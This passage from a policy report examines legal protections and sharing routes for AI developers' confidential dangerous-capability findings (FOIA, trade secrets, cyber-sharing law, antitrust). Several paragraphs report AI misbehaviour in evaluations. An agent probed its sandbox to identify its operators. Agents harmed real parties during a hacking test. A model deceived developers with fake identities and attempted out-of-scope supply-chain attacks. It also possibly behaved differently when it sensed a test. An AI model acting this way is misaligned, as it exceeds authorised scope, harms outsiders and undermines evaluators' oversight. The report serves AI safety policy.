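Exemption 4 also doesn't fully cover the institute's own work, because it applies only to information "obtained from a person", and a federal agency doesn't count as a person under it. If the American institute repeats the developer's tests and writes up the results, it can withhold the parts that would reveal what the company told it, but the rest needs other protection. One option is a cooperative research and development agreement, the type of contract NIST used for its consortium of AI companies. Federal law lets an agency withhold results from such joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. Neither the government nor the companies appear to have published the testing agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether they are this type of contract.

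Before an agency releases a company's confidential information, it must usually notify the company and consider its objections. The company can then sue to stop the release. If the report goes to the president's immediate staff, FOIA does not apply, and the public generally cannot request it until five years after the president leaves office. Journalists may therefore find it harder to get findings that the institute passes to the White House.

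### Officials who disclose

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or certain other confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine and dismissal. Courts have read the act to cover at least everything in FOIA's Exemption 4, so an agency generally cannot release an exempt report at its own discretion.

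The act protects both voluntary briefings and compulsory filings, but companies cannot sue to enforce it, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). They can still use general administrative law to challenge an agency's decision to release their information. The act does not cover disclosures that another law authorises, and most of it applies only to current federal employees. An official who leaves for a competitor and discloses the information there would more likely face a charge or lawsuit under trade secret theft law.

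Britain has no general equivalent. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers subjects such as defence and intelligence, and would not obviously cover a model's test scores. Since 2023 it has been a crime to pass trade secrets to a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Otherwise, a developer depends mainly on officials' employment terms and the civil law of confidence for protection.

### Two American laws for security information

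The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 offers stronger protection for a narrower range of material. Under the Act, a company can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about threats to infrastructure such as power grids and expressly claim protection for it. If the department accepts the claim, the submission becomes protected critical infrastructure information, which is exempt from FOIA and state public-records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither the government nor anyone else may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

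The substation flaw would probably qualify for protection. The help with growing a virus probably would not, unless the company could connect it to the security of particular infrastructure. Emailing only the American institute would not secure protection, because the institute is in the Commerce Department and Homeland Security runs the programme. A developer that briefs officials by telephone can claim protection if it follows up in writing.

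The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", which include security flaws and ways of exploiting them, and "defensive measures". It exempts both from FOIA, limits liability for sharing them, and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an antitrust exemption and confidential treatment of proprietary information. A company generally has to send the information through Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits. A security flaw and a program that exploits it fit the definition, but a statement that a model solved 80% of a set of hacking tasks probably does not, because it doesn't describe a particular threat.

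The 2015 act may also expire soon. Congress wrote it to last ten years, and it lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February 2026, and Congress extended the act again in September. That extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the act until 2035, but as of early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

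If the act lapses, information that companies have already shared stays protected, but reports sent afterward do not get the same protection. A lapse would especially affect Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws. Industry associations told House leaders in July that, by the administration's own account, Gold Eagle depends on the act. A developer with a serious hacking finding might reasonably wait for a renewal before reporting it, although a power company would be better protected if the developer didn't wait.

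### Europe and California

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in the process, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article covers a Safety and Security Model Report and probably also a company's briefing to the AI Office about the report. A conversation unconnected to the act would be covered instead by EU officials' general duty to keep professional secrets.

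Article 78 makes exceptions for whistleblowers and journalists by referring to the EU's trade secrets directive, which allows people to reveal secrets when exercising freedom of expression or exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. It also doesn't stop authorities from issuing warnings. Members of the public can request the Commission's documents under a separate regulation, but the Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A campaigner could argue that a model's ability to help make a virus creates such an interest. The Commission would probably reply that publishing the details would increase the danger, which is a persuasive reason to withhold the prompts but a weaker one to withhold the fact that the company reported something.

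In Britain, section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that a public body received from someone else if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. Officials do not have to weigh the public interest separately, but a court would consider it in deciding whether there was a breach. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. This exemption applies only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

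AISI's own test results raise the same difficulty as its American counterpart's, because AISI did not get them from the developer. To withhold them, it would have to rely on section 43, the national security exemption, or the exemption for unfinished research that it plans to publish. Anything it received from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has near-complete protection, because the centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the act exempts information from the intelligence agencies.

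California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, along with the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers file with the Office of Emergency Services. The office must also restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them. The exemption doesn't cover findings that a developer voluntarily shares with the office outside these reports, so the developer would have to rely on California's general protections for trade secrets and official information.

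| Protection | Does it cover a voluntary briefing? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| US FOIA, Exemption 4 | Yes | Results that officials produce themselves |
| US Trade Secrets Act | Yes | Disclosures that another law authorises |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Yes, if the company submits it to Homeland Security and claims protection | Findings unrelated to infrastructure, such as most biological ones |
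| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Yes, for threat indicators and defensive measures | General test scores; the act ends on 11 December 2026 unless renewed |
| UK sections 41 and 43 | Yes | Results that officials produce themselves get less protection |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Only if officials obtain the information in applying the act | Whistleblowing and official warnings |
| California SB 53 exemption | No, only reports filed under the law | Anything a developer volunteers beyond those reports |

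### Litigants and legislators

If a hospital or power company sues the developer, a court can order the developer to produce its own copy of the findings, even if public-records laws exempt the government's copy. The judge can limit who reads the document, for example to the lawyers and expert witnesses, which protects the developer's trade secrets but does not help it win the case. Even designating the findings as protected critical infrastructure information keeps only the submission itself out of a lawsuit, so a claimant can still use the same facts from another source.

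Sharing can also make a document easier for litigants to get. Suppose the developer's lawyers wrote a confidential memo on the legal risks of releasing the model. Attorney-client privilege would normally keep the memo from someone suing the developer. But if the developer gives it to officials, most federal appeals courts will treat the privilege as lost against everyone, even if the officials promised secrecy. Only the federal appeals court in St. Louis has clearly accepted that a company can waive privilege for the government alone, in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). The 2002 and 2015 acts both preserve privilege for submissions they cover. For other briefings, a developer should leave its lawyers' advice out of what it sends.

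Legislators are harder to refuse than journalists. FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and a committee can subpoena either the agency or the company. Once a committee has a report, confidentiality depends mostly on the committee's rules. The Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings, so only the Senate could discipline a senator who read the substation report aloud at a hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting.

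British select committees can also call for papers, and often publish the replies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the AI minister in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) what reporting requirements covered incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and told him she intended to publish his answer. Liam Byrne, who chairs another committee, got information that ministers had been unwilling to give. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to him that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The letter did not disclose what the tests had found.

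### Thieves, insiders and the models themselves

Laws that limit disclosure don't stop hackers, so protecting shared findings from theft depends on good security. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department included NIST. In January 2024, hackers broke into a US government system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. Investigators found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but the system was a convenient target because it held so many companies' weaknesses in one place. A government office that collected findings from every leading AI developer would be a convenient target for the same reason.

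The simplest precaution is to send less information. Officials deciding whether to warn electricity companies need to know about the substation flaw, but few of them need the prompts. The developer could email a two-page summary and let a few named testers read the appendix on its own systems. Officials would then have less evidence to check if they later doubted the developer's account, so for a serious finding they might reasonably want to keep a sealed copy of the appendix.

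Developers and institutes can sign a non-disclosure agreement that specifies what is confidential, who may see it, what they may use it for, and when they must return or destroy it. Such an agreement is especially useful for binding contractors, whom the Trade Secrets Act mostly does not cover. An agency cannot use a contract to escape freedom-of-information law, but in the United States a signed promise is good evidence of the assurance of privacy that the Supreme Court discussed in *Argus Leader*. A non-disclosure agreement also cannot lawfully stop staff from using the whistleblower protections in American and British law. According to the Federal Register, the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 is supposed to include requirements on secrecy, insider risk and intellectual property, but the framework is unpublished.

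Pistillo and Stix want institutes to protect findings more strictly the closer a capability comes to being dangerous, and to classify them if necessary. In the United States, information can be classified as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much its disclosure could damage national security. Agencies can also mark unclassified material as "controlled", which restricts its distribution without requiring readers to have a security clearance. Britain uses official, secret and top secret, and Pistillo and Stix think AISI most likely handles developers' information at the lowest of these levels, with extra markings to show that it is sensitive and commercial. Properly classified information is exempt from FOIA in the United States. In Britain, classified information can be withheld only if officials show that an exemption such as national security applies.

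Classification also excludes people who could help. American clearances go almost entirely to citizens, and many researchers at American AI companies are foreign. If the NSA found that a model had passed its classified threshold, the engineer best able to fix the safeguards might not be allowed to read why. Pistillo and Stix suggest clearing selected company staff, but this takes time and would leave a few people deciding what to tell their colleagues. Classification could also affect the institutes' recruitment, because British clearances above the basic level usually require several years' residence in the country. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes AISI's red team as led by an American, Xander Davies.

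A clearance doesn't guarantee discretion either. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old air national guardsman with a top-secret clearance, for posting classified documents in an online chat group. With commercial secrets, a more ordinary risk is that an official who has read several developers' reports takes a job at one of them, still knowing what the others disclosed. Onwurah's letter also asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information held by ARIA, a public research funder, after its chair, Matt Clifford, took a role at Anthropic. She did not allege that anything had leaked, and ARIA does not test models for the government.

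The model under test can itself reveal secrets. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer, had worked out from inside a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) which organisation was running it. The agent also inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If the same computers held developers' reports, a capable agent might find those too.

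AISI had a more serious failure that summer, when agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test. One of the models was Anthropic's Mythos 5, and AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests after the failure. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its work around the start of October: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs them. A developer deciding whether to give a government an unreleased model with its safeguards off should ask about these arrangements before asking about FOIA, because a model that gets out during a test could do more harm than a leaked report.

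### Who decides what an institute publishes

The institute may want to publish a finding even if nobody outside can force its release. Neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published a rule on who has the final say when the finding concerns an unreleased model. The government controls its own reports, but the developer may have a contractual right to object to the release of its secrets. The developer also has informal influence. AISI relies on companies' goodwill for access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and this gives it a reason to soften what it publishes.

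In late 2024, the two institutes jointly published the first detailed reports on named models that they had tested before release. The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model, and the one on OpenAI's o1 came out on 18 December, 13 days after the full model. Both covered several subjects and included unfavourable findings. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Anthropic model sometimes outperformed human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when it had specialist software, and publicly available jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. Such reports were rare. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed evaluations, although AISI had by then tested 22 models that it did not name.

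AISI moved faster in April 2026, publishing its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, while only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic had already told the public that the model was dangerous, so publication did the company little harm.

AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September 2026, is a better test of the institute's independence. AISI had tested the model before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and tried to slip malicious code into open-source projects outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra often asked permission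 first, and when an automated reply told it to use its judgement, it sometimes took that as approval. AISI warned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

These results are much less reassuring than what OpenAI told customers. OpenAI's system card, the safety document for the model, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Across more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Both sets of results could be correct, since they come from different tasks. AISI published its report 25 days after OpenAI began the rollout, too late for anyone who had to decide on launch day whether to use the model.

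The Astra report is narrower than those of 2024. It covers one kind of misbehaviour, compares three models, and came from Britain alone. The American institute has stopped publishing its research. But as recently as July 2026, the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Officials testing such a model don't need its developer's cooperation and have fewer of its secrets to protect, so an institute can more easily publish unfavourable findings when the developer has shared nothing with it.

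OpenAI does not seem to have punished AISI for the Astra report. On 1 December AISI published another study, in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models' safeguards were off, which AISI could hardly have arranged without OpenAI's help. ITPro, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI withheld two other new models from AISI in September, but it did so at the White House's request and before AISI published its Astra findings.

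Developers also publish what institutes find. OpenAI disclosed in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI published this account two months after the work, as an example of successful cooperation. A company has less reason to publicize a problem it could not fix or an official request it refused.

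### Whether secrecy hides inaction

If developers report dangerous findings in confidence and officials do nothing, the public may never know. Secrecy that protects a company's methods can also protect the company and officials from blame. For example, The New York Times watched AISI's testers get a chatbot to give them a recipe for anthrax, and agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons. This may well have kept would-be attackers away from the weakest model, but it also kept customers from asking its developer what it was doing about the problem. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, listed independent verification of safety claims and evidence of safety before release among the gaps in British policy.

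American rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. But the officials who might be embarrassed usually decide what to classify, and courts rarely overrule them on national security.

Delayed publication is the most practical answer. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if it hasn't been fixed. A fixed date puts pressure on everyone who knows about a problem, and an institute could agree on a similar deadline with developers. This would work well for the substation flaw. In the virus case, no patch will ever make the prompts safe to publish, so the institute would have to withhold them permanently.

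A summary could still show whether anyone acted on a finding, without helping an attacker much. It could give the date of the report, the general type of danger, whether officials asked for changes and whether the company made them. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, though not of companies' internal risk assessments. Anonymity offers little protection when so few companies build the most advanced models, and a summary vague enough to hide the company may also hide whether anyone acted. Naming the company after a delay would be more useful, but it would give developers another reason not to report.

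Some legislators could see the full record in secret. The intelligence committees in Congress already oversee the NSA, and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ. Neither arrangement clearly covers a testing institute in a civilian department. The British committee complained in its report for 2021–22 that its powers had not kept up as security work moved into ordinary departments.

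Legislators who learn a secret may also be unable to do much with it. In 2003, after a classified briefing on the NSA's surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter and released it after The New York Times revealed the programme in 2005. A legislator reading the substation report would have the same trouble judging whether officials had done enough, unless the rules also gave access to a cleared adviser who understands AI models.

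## Who else receives a shared finding

The American institute might want to share the substation report with others after receiving it. The Energy Department could warn power companies, British testers could check whether other models have the same abilities, and competing developers could copy a safeguard that worked. But the developer may have agreed to share the report only with the institute.

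### Other agencies in the same government

American developers can start with a single contact, because the commerce secretary made CAISI industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI, according to NIST. But CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which a finding can reach many other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the members at its founding in November 2024:

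- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. They have expertise that a small institute lacks, for example in nuclear and biological weapons. The members develop tests with CAISI and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

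In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) said the taskforce also aims to distribute findings to national security agencies for use in their own work, which goes well beyond testing AI. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer to keep quiet about a software flaw it could exploit. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding when to keep such flaws secret. A developer that wants the substation software repaired should therefore also tell the company that makes it.

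The taskforce cannot restrict a model, but a finding can easily reach officials who can. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The commerce secretary oversees both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic, so a test result could reach an enforcement office without leaving the Commerce Department. The Brennan Center, a law and policy organization at New York University, wrote that the June controls had made it even harder to predict how the administration would act on what it learned from its own tests or from outside. Some critics told AP that the institute's informal reporting to a White House office could lead officials to alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others thought it might bring the institute more influence and money.

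CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST said in its briefing that such memoranda can be used to share test results confidentially, but it is unclear whether the GSA sees results for unreleased models. If it does, a developer could lose government contracts over a bad result, even if the GSA has no power to regulate it.

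The earlier example with invented numbers shows how additional readers can change a developer's decision. In that example, the developer stayed silent if the chance of restrictions was above 22%. Suppose each agency that reads the finding has a 5% chance of getting the model restricted, independently of the others. With n agencies, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 19% for four agencies, 23% for five and 40% for ten. The developer would share the finding with four agencies but not with five. Real agencies consult one another, so the risk probably grows more slowly than this. More readers can also mean better advice, but with ten agencies the benefit of sharing would have to rise from 2 to about 3.6 to make up for the added risk.

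Even wide sharing may miss the people who most need a warning. CISA works with the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, but the White House left it out of its new AI task force, Geller (2026) reported in November in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told him that the task force could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. The agency still has some role, since it joined the NSA and the American testing institute in October in publishing voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

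### Two ways to route a finding

A developer would have less to fear from onward sharing if it knew in advance who would receive each kind of information. In their reporting scheme, Kolt and colleagues sort information into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Only governments receive the first category, which includes a model's architecture, training data, compute and planned training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers in the scheme all receive the other two, which include test results, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and details of safeguards and internal security.

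Competitors would therefore learn what dangerous things a company's model can do, but not how the company built it. In the substation case, they would learn that an unreleased model is very good at finding flaws in industrial software, which is a strong hint about the company's next product. The categories also overlap. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions can both act as a safeguard and make the model more capable, and they do not draw a precise line between safeguards and capabilities.

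Kolt and colleagues also set conditions for the recipients. A government body should be able to protect the information, understand it, respond to it and act impartially. Outside experts should know a field that officials know less well and be good at spotting ways to exploit a system. Kolt and colleagues suggest a cybersecurity agency might receive the hacking findings and a biosecurity agency the biological ones. Fewer officials would then read each finding, but the developer would have to deal with several offices, which Mulani and Whittlestone wanted to avoid.

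O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, would have one office receive the reports and sort them. They wrote for the United States while President Biden's reporting order was in force, and adapted the way security researchers report software flaws. By dual-use capabilities they mean roughly what this report calls dangerous capabilities, with the reminder that many of them are also useful for defence. A finding would go through five steps:

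1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer or an outside researcher, so developers should have a procedure for receiving outside reports.
2. The finder sends evidence to a coordinator, a government office chosen by Congress. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary.
3. The coordinator decides which reports are important enough to pass on. To make this easier, developers and agencies would agree on common terms for describing and ranking capabilities.
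4. The coordinator sends those reports to defenders. These are mainly working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency, but they also include AI companies and the firms that supply computing power.
5. The defenders analyse the capability and prepare for it before the public learns of it.

The coordinator could split the substation report, sending the software flaw to an infrastructure group and the finding about help with growing a virus to a biology group. The infrastructure group might be able to use the model itself. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, a developer finds a hacking capability before release, and officials and AI companies use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. In their slower biological example, someone improves an openly available design tool so that it gives real help with designing pathogens, and governments follow its progress while they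 gradually develop countermeasures.

A coordinating office would spare the developer from answering many agencies and the agencies from reading unimportant reports. But the developer would no longer choose who receives its findings, and some recipients could act against it. For example, O'Brien and colleagues note that suppliers of computing power could help verify and enforce a developer's compliance with rules. They recommend stronger reporting requirements alongside the office because they do not expect goodwill to be enough.

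They also warned that if definitions were vague, developers worried about liability might report too much and swamp the coordinator, while those unsure whether a legal protection covered a report might stay silent. Many of the experts they interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague.

Congress does not appear to have created such an office. Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse, handles software flaws, and TRAINS already distributes some findings about models. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that no agency is clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, and TRAINS doesn't fully solve that problem. The taskforce has obvious members to receive a hacking or biological finding, but it is less clear who should prepare for a model that deceives the people overseeing it.

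### A second government

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

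The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

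The security argument has some merit, because a model that can find flaws in government software could do harm if it leaked from a foreign testing laboratory. But British agencies use much of the same software and also need time to fix it. AISI is also much better funded than the American institute, so making it wait could delay the more thorough tests.

Britain's public response was mild. The government said it was still working closely with the United States and both companies, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Officials played down the effect on AISI, although Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week arguing that AISI should play a leading role in AI safety.

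On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The newspaper credited lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon from Google, which the reported request had not covered (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI's December study of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that OpenAI was still cooperating. Narayan said he was "very confident" about future access, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

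A developer caught between two governments will probably side with the one that can harm it more. Anthropic had already been subject to the June controls, while Britain had only a voluntary agreement to rely on. The episode also gives any developer that finds British testing inconvenient an excuse to avoid it.

### What institutes pass to each other

A developer can also lose control of a finding when one institute passes it to another. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with AISI, and both joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's members agreed to share research and test results "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tried to make that phrase more precise by asking whether the information could include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help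 someone build more capable AI or otherwise threaten national security.

If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should share the information with the network. If either answer is yes, they should withhold it for now, though they might still give it to a close ally. They should decide unclear cases one by one. The table shows how Thurnherr sorts the main categories.

| Share | Decide case by case | Withhold for now |
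|---|---|---|
| Lessons from running an institute | Results of pre-release tests, after release | Results of pre-release tests, before release |
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Results of tests carried out after release | Access to unreleased models |
| Software for running tests | Detailed test methods | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Early research, risk estimates and forecasts | Model weights, private training data and other company secrets |

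Warning another country about a dangerous capability is most useful before the model's release, but that is when Thurnherr would have the institutes withhold the results. The main reason for withholding them is that companies might stop sharing results if they were passed on too widely. A leaked result could also show competitors or hostile governments which lines of research are worth pursuing. These are good reasons to withhold a full report, but withholding a specific software flaw seems too cautious. An institute could warn foreign electricity companies about the flaw without saying which model found it.

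Sharing in the first column could make developers' work easier. If the institutes agree on how to test a model, a company is less likely to face conflicting demands.

Intelligence agencies have an older way of limiting onward sharing, called originator control. A service that receives information from another normally needs the originator's consent to pass it to a third party. American agencies mark some classified documents ORCON, for "originator controlled". If the American institute gave AISI the substation report on these terms, AISI would need the institute's permission before telling the French government.

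This veto would belong to the American institute. The developer would have a say only if its agreement with the institute required consultation. If AISI repeated the tests, it would become the originator of the new results and could argue that it needed nobody's permission to share them. A veto can also delay a warning. If the American institute took two weeks to answer, French electricity companies might hear about the flaw two weeks late.

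Courts can override originator control. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The paragraphs were based on information from American intelligence, and the United States had warned that publishing them could damage intelligence sharing. One factor in the judges' decision was that an American court had already made findings about his mistreatment. Parliament responded in 2013 with a law that largely prevents courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence material in such cases, though it did not write the law with a company's test results in mind.

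### Competing companies

Developers also share findings with each other. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to do so voluntarily, after about a year of work with lawyers and technical experts on what it should cover. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks and ways to corrupt its training data.
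- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who may be responsible and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking, work on weapons of mass destruction, or acting autonomously.

A company has good reasons to share a jailbreak with competitors, because it may also work on their models and they may share their own in return. The company has less reason to share a finding about a capability of concern, because that finding describes its own product and may reveal how far ahead it is.

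The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that Forum members shared the information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no figures and no examples of capability findings, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share such findings. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes.

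In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to share information for detecting adversarial distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. All three lose money if this succeeds, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would tell each other about an alarming test result.

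Governments receive nothing directly under the agreement, which limits sharing to the Frontier Model Forum's members. The Forum's founding mandate was to create a secure way for industry, civil society and government to share information, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. But in February 2026 the Forum still described channels to governments as something it would add "as needed". Members can report to officials separately, but a government that wants to know what members have told each other has to ask them.

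Some developers also don't receive shared findings because they are not members of the Forum. These include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and all start-ups and smaller companies, as Just Security points out. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models.

### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law makes some of this sharing risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak is unlikely to violate the law. The risk is greater if OpenAI tells Anthropic that its next model can break into a power grid, so it will delay the release until June. Anthropic would learn how capable a competing product is and when it will be released, and might decide it can take longer over its own.

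Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that if the two companies agreed to wait, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Good intentions might not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let companies decide that competition itself is harmful.

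Companies also have little official guidance. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary from aicentral, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could legally share even when working together against model copying (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*). Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion, but Just Security notes that this often takes months, and a finding about a new model may be out of date by then.

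The agencies said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate on capabilities or release dates. The Forum's members can therefore share information about vulnerabilities and threats with more confidence than information about capabilities of concern.

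Having officials present would not remove the antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials knew of and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Developers who discuss findings in a consultative forum should therefore keep release plans out of the discussion, even when officials attend. They could also report to the institute separately and let it decide what their competitors need to know.

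Antitrust enforcers think the industry's worries are exaggerated. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from competition. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*). The law is uncertain, but a company that would rather not share its findings may also use that uncertainty as an excuse.

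According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable, a narrow exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had become part of an annual defence bill by September. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. As described, it would protect companies that warn each other about a dangerous model, but not those that agree to delay one.

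## What governments and developers can promise each other in advance

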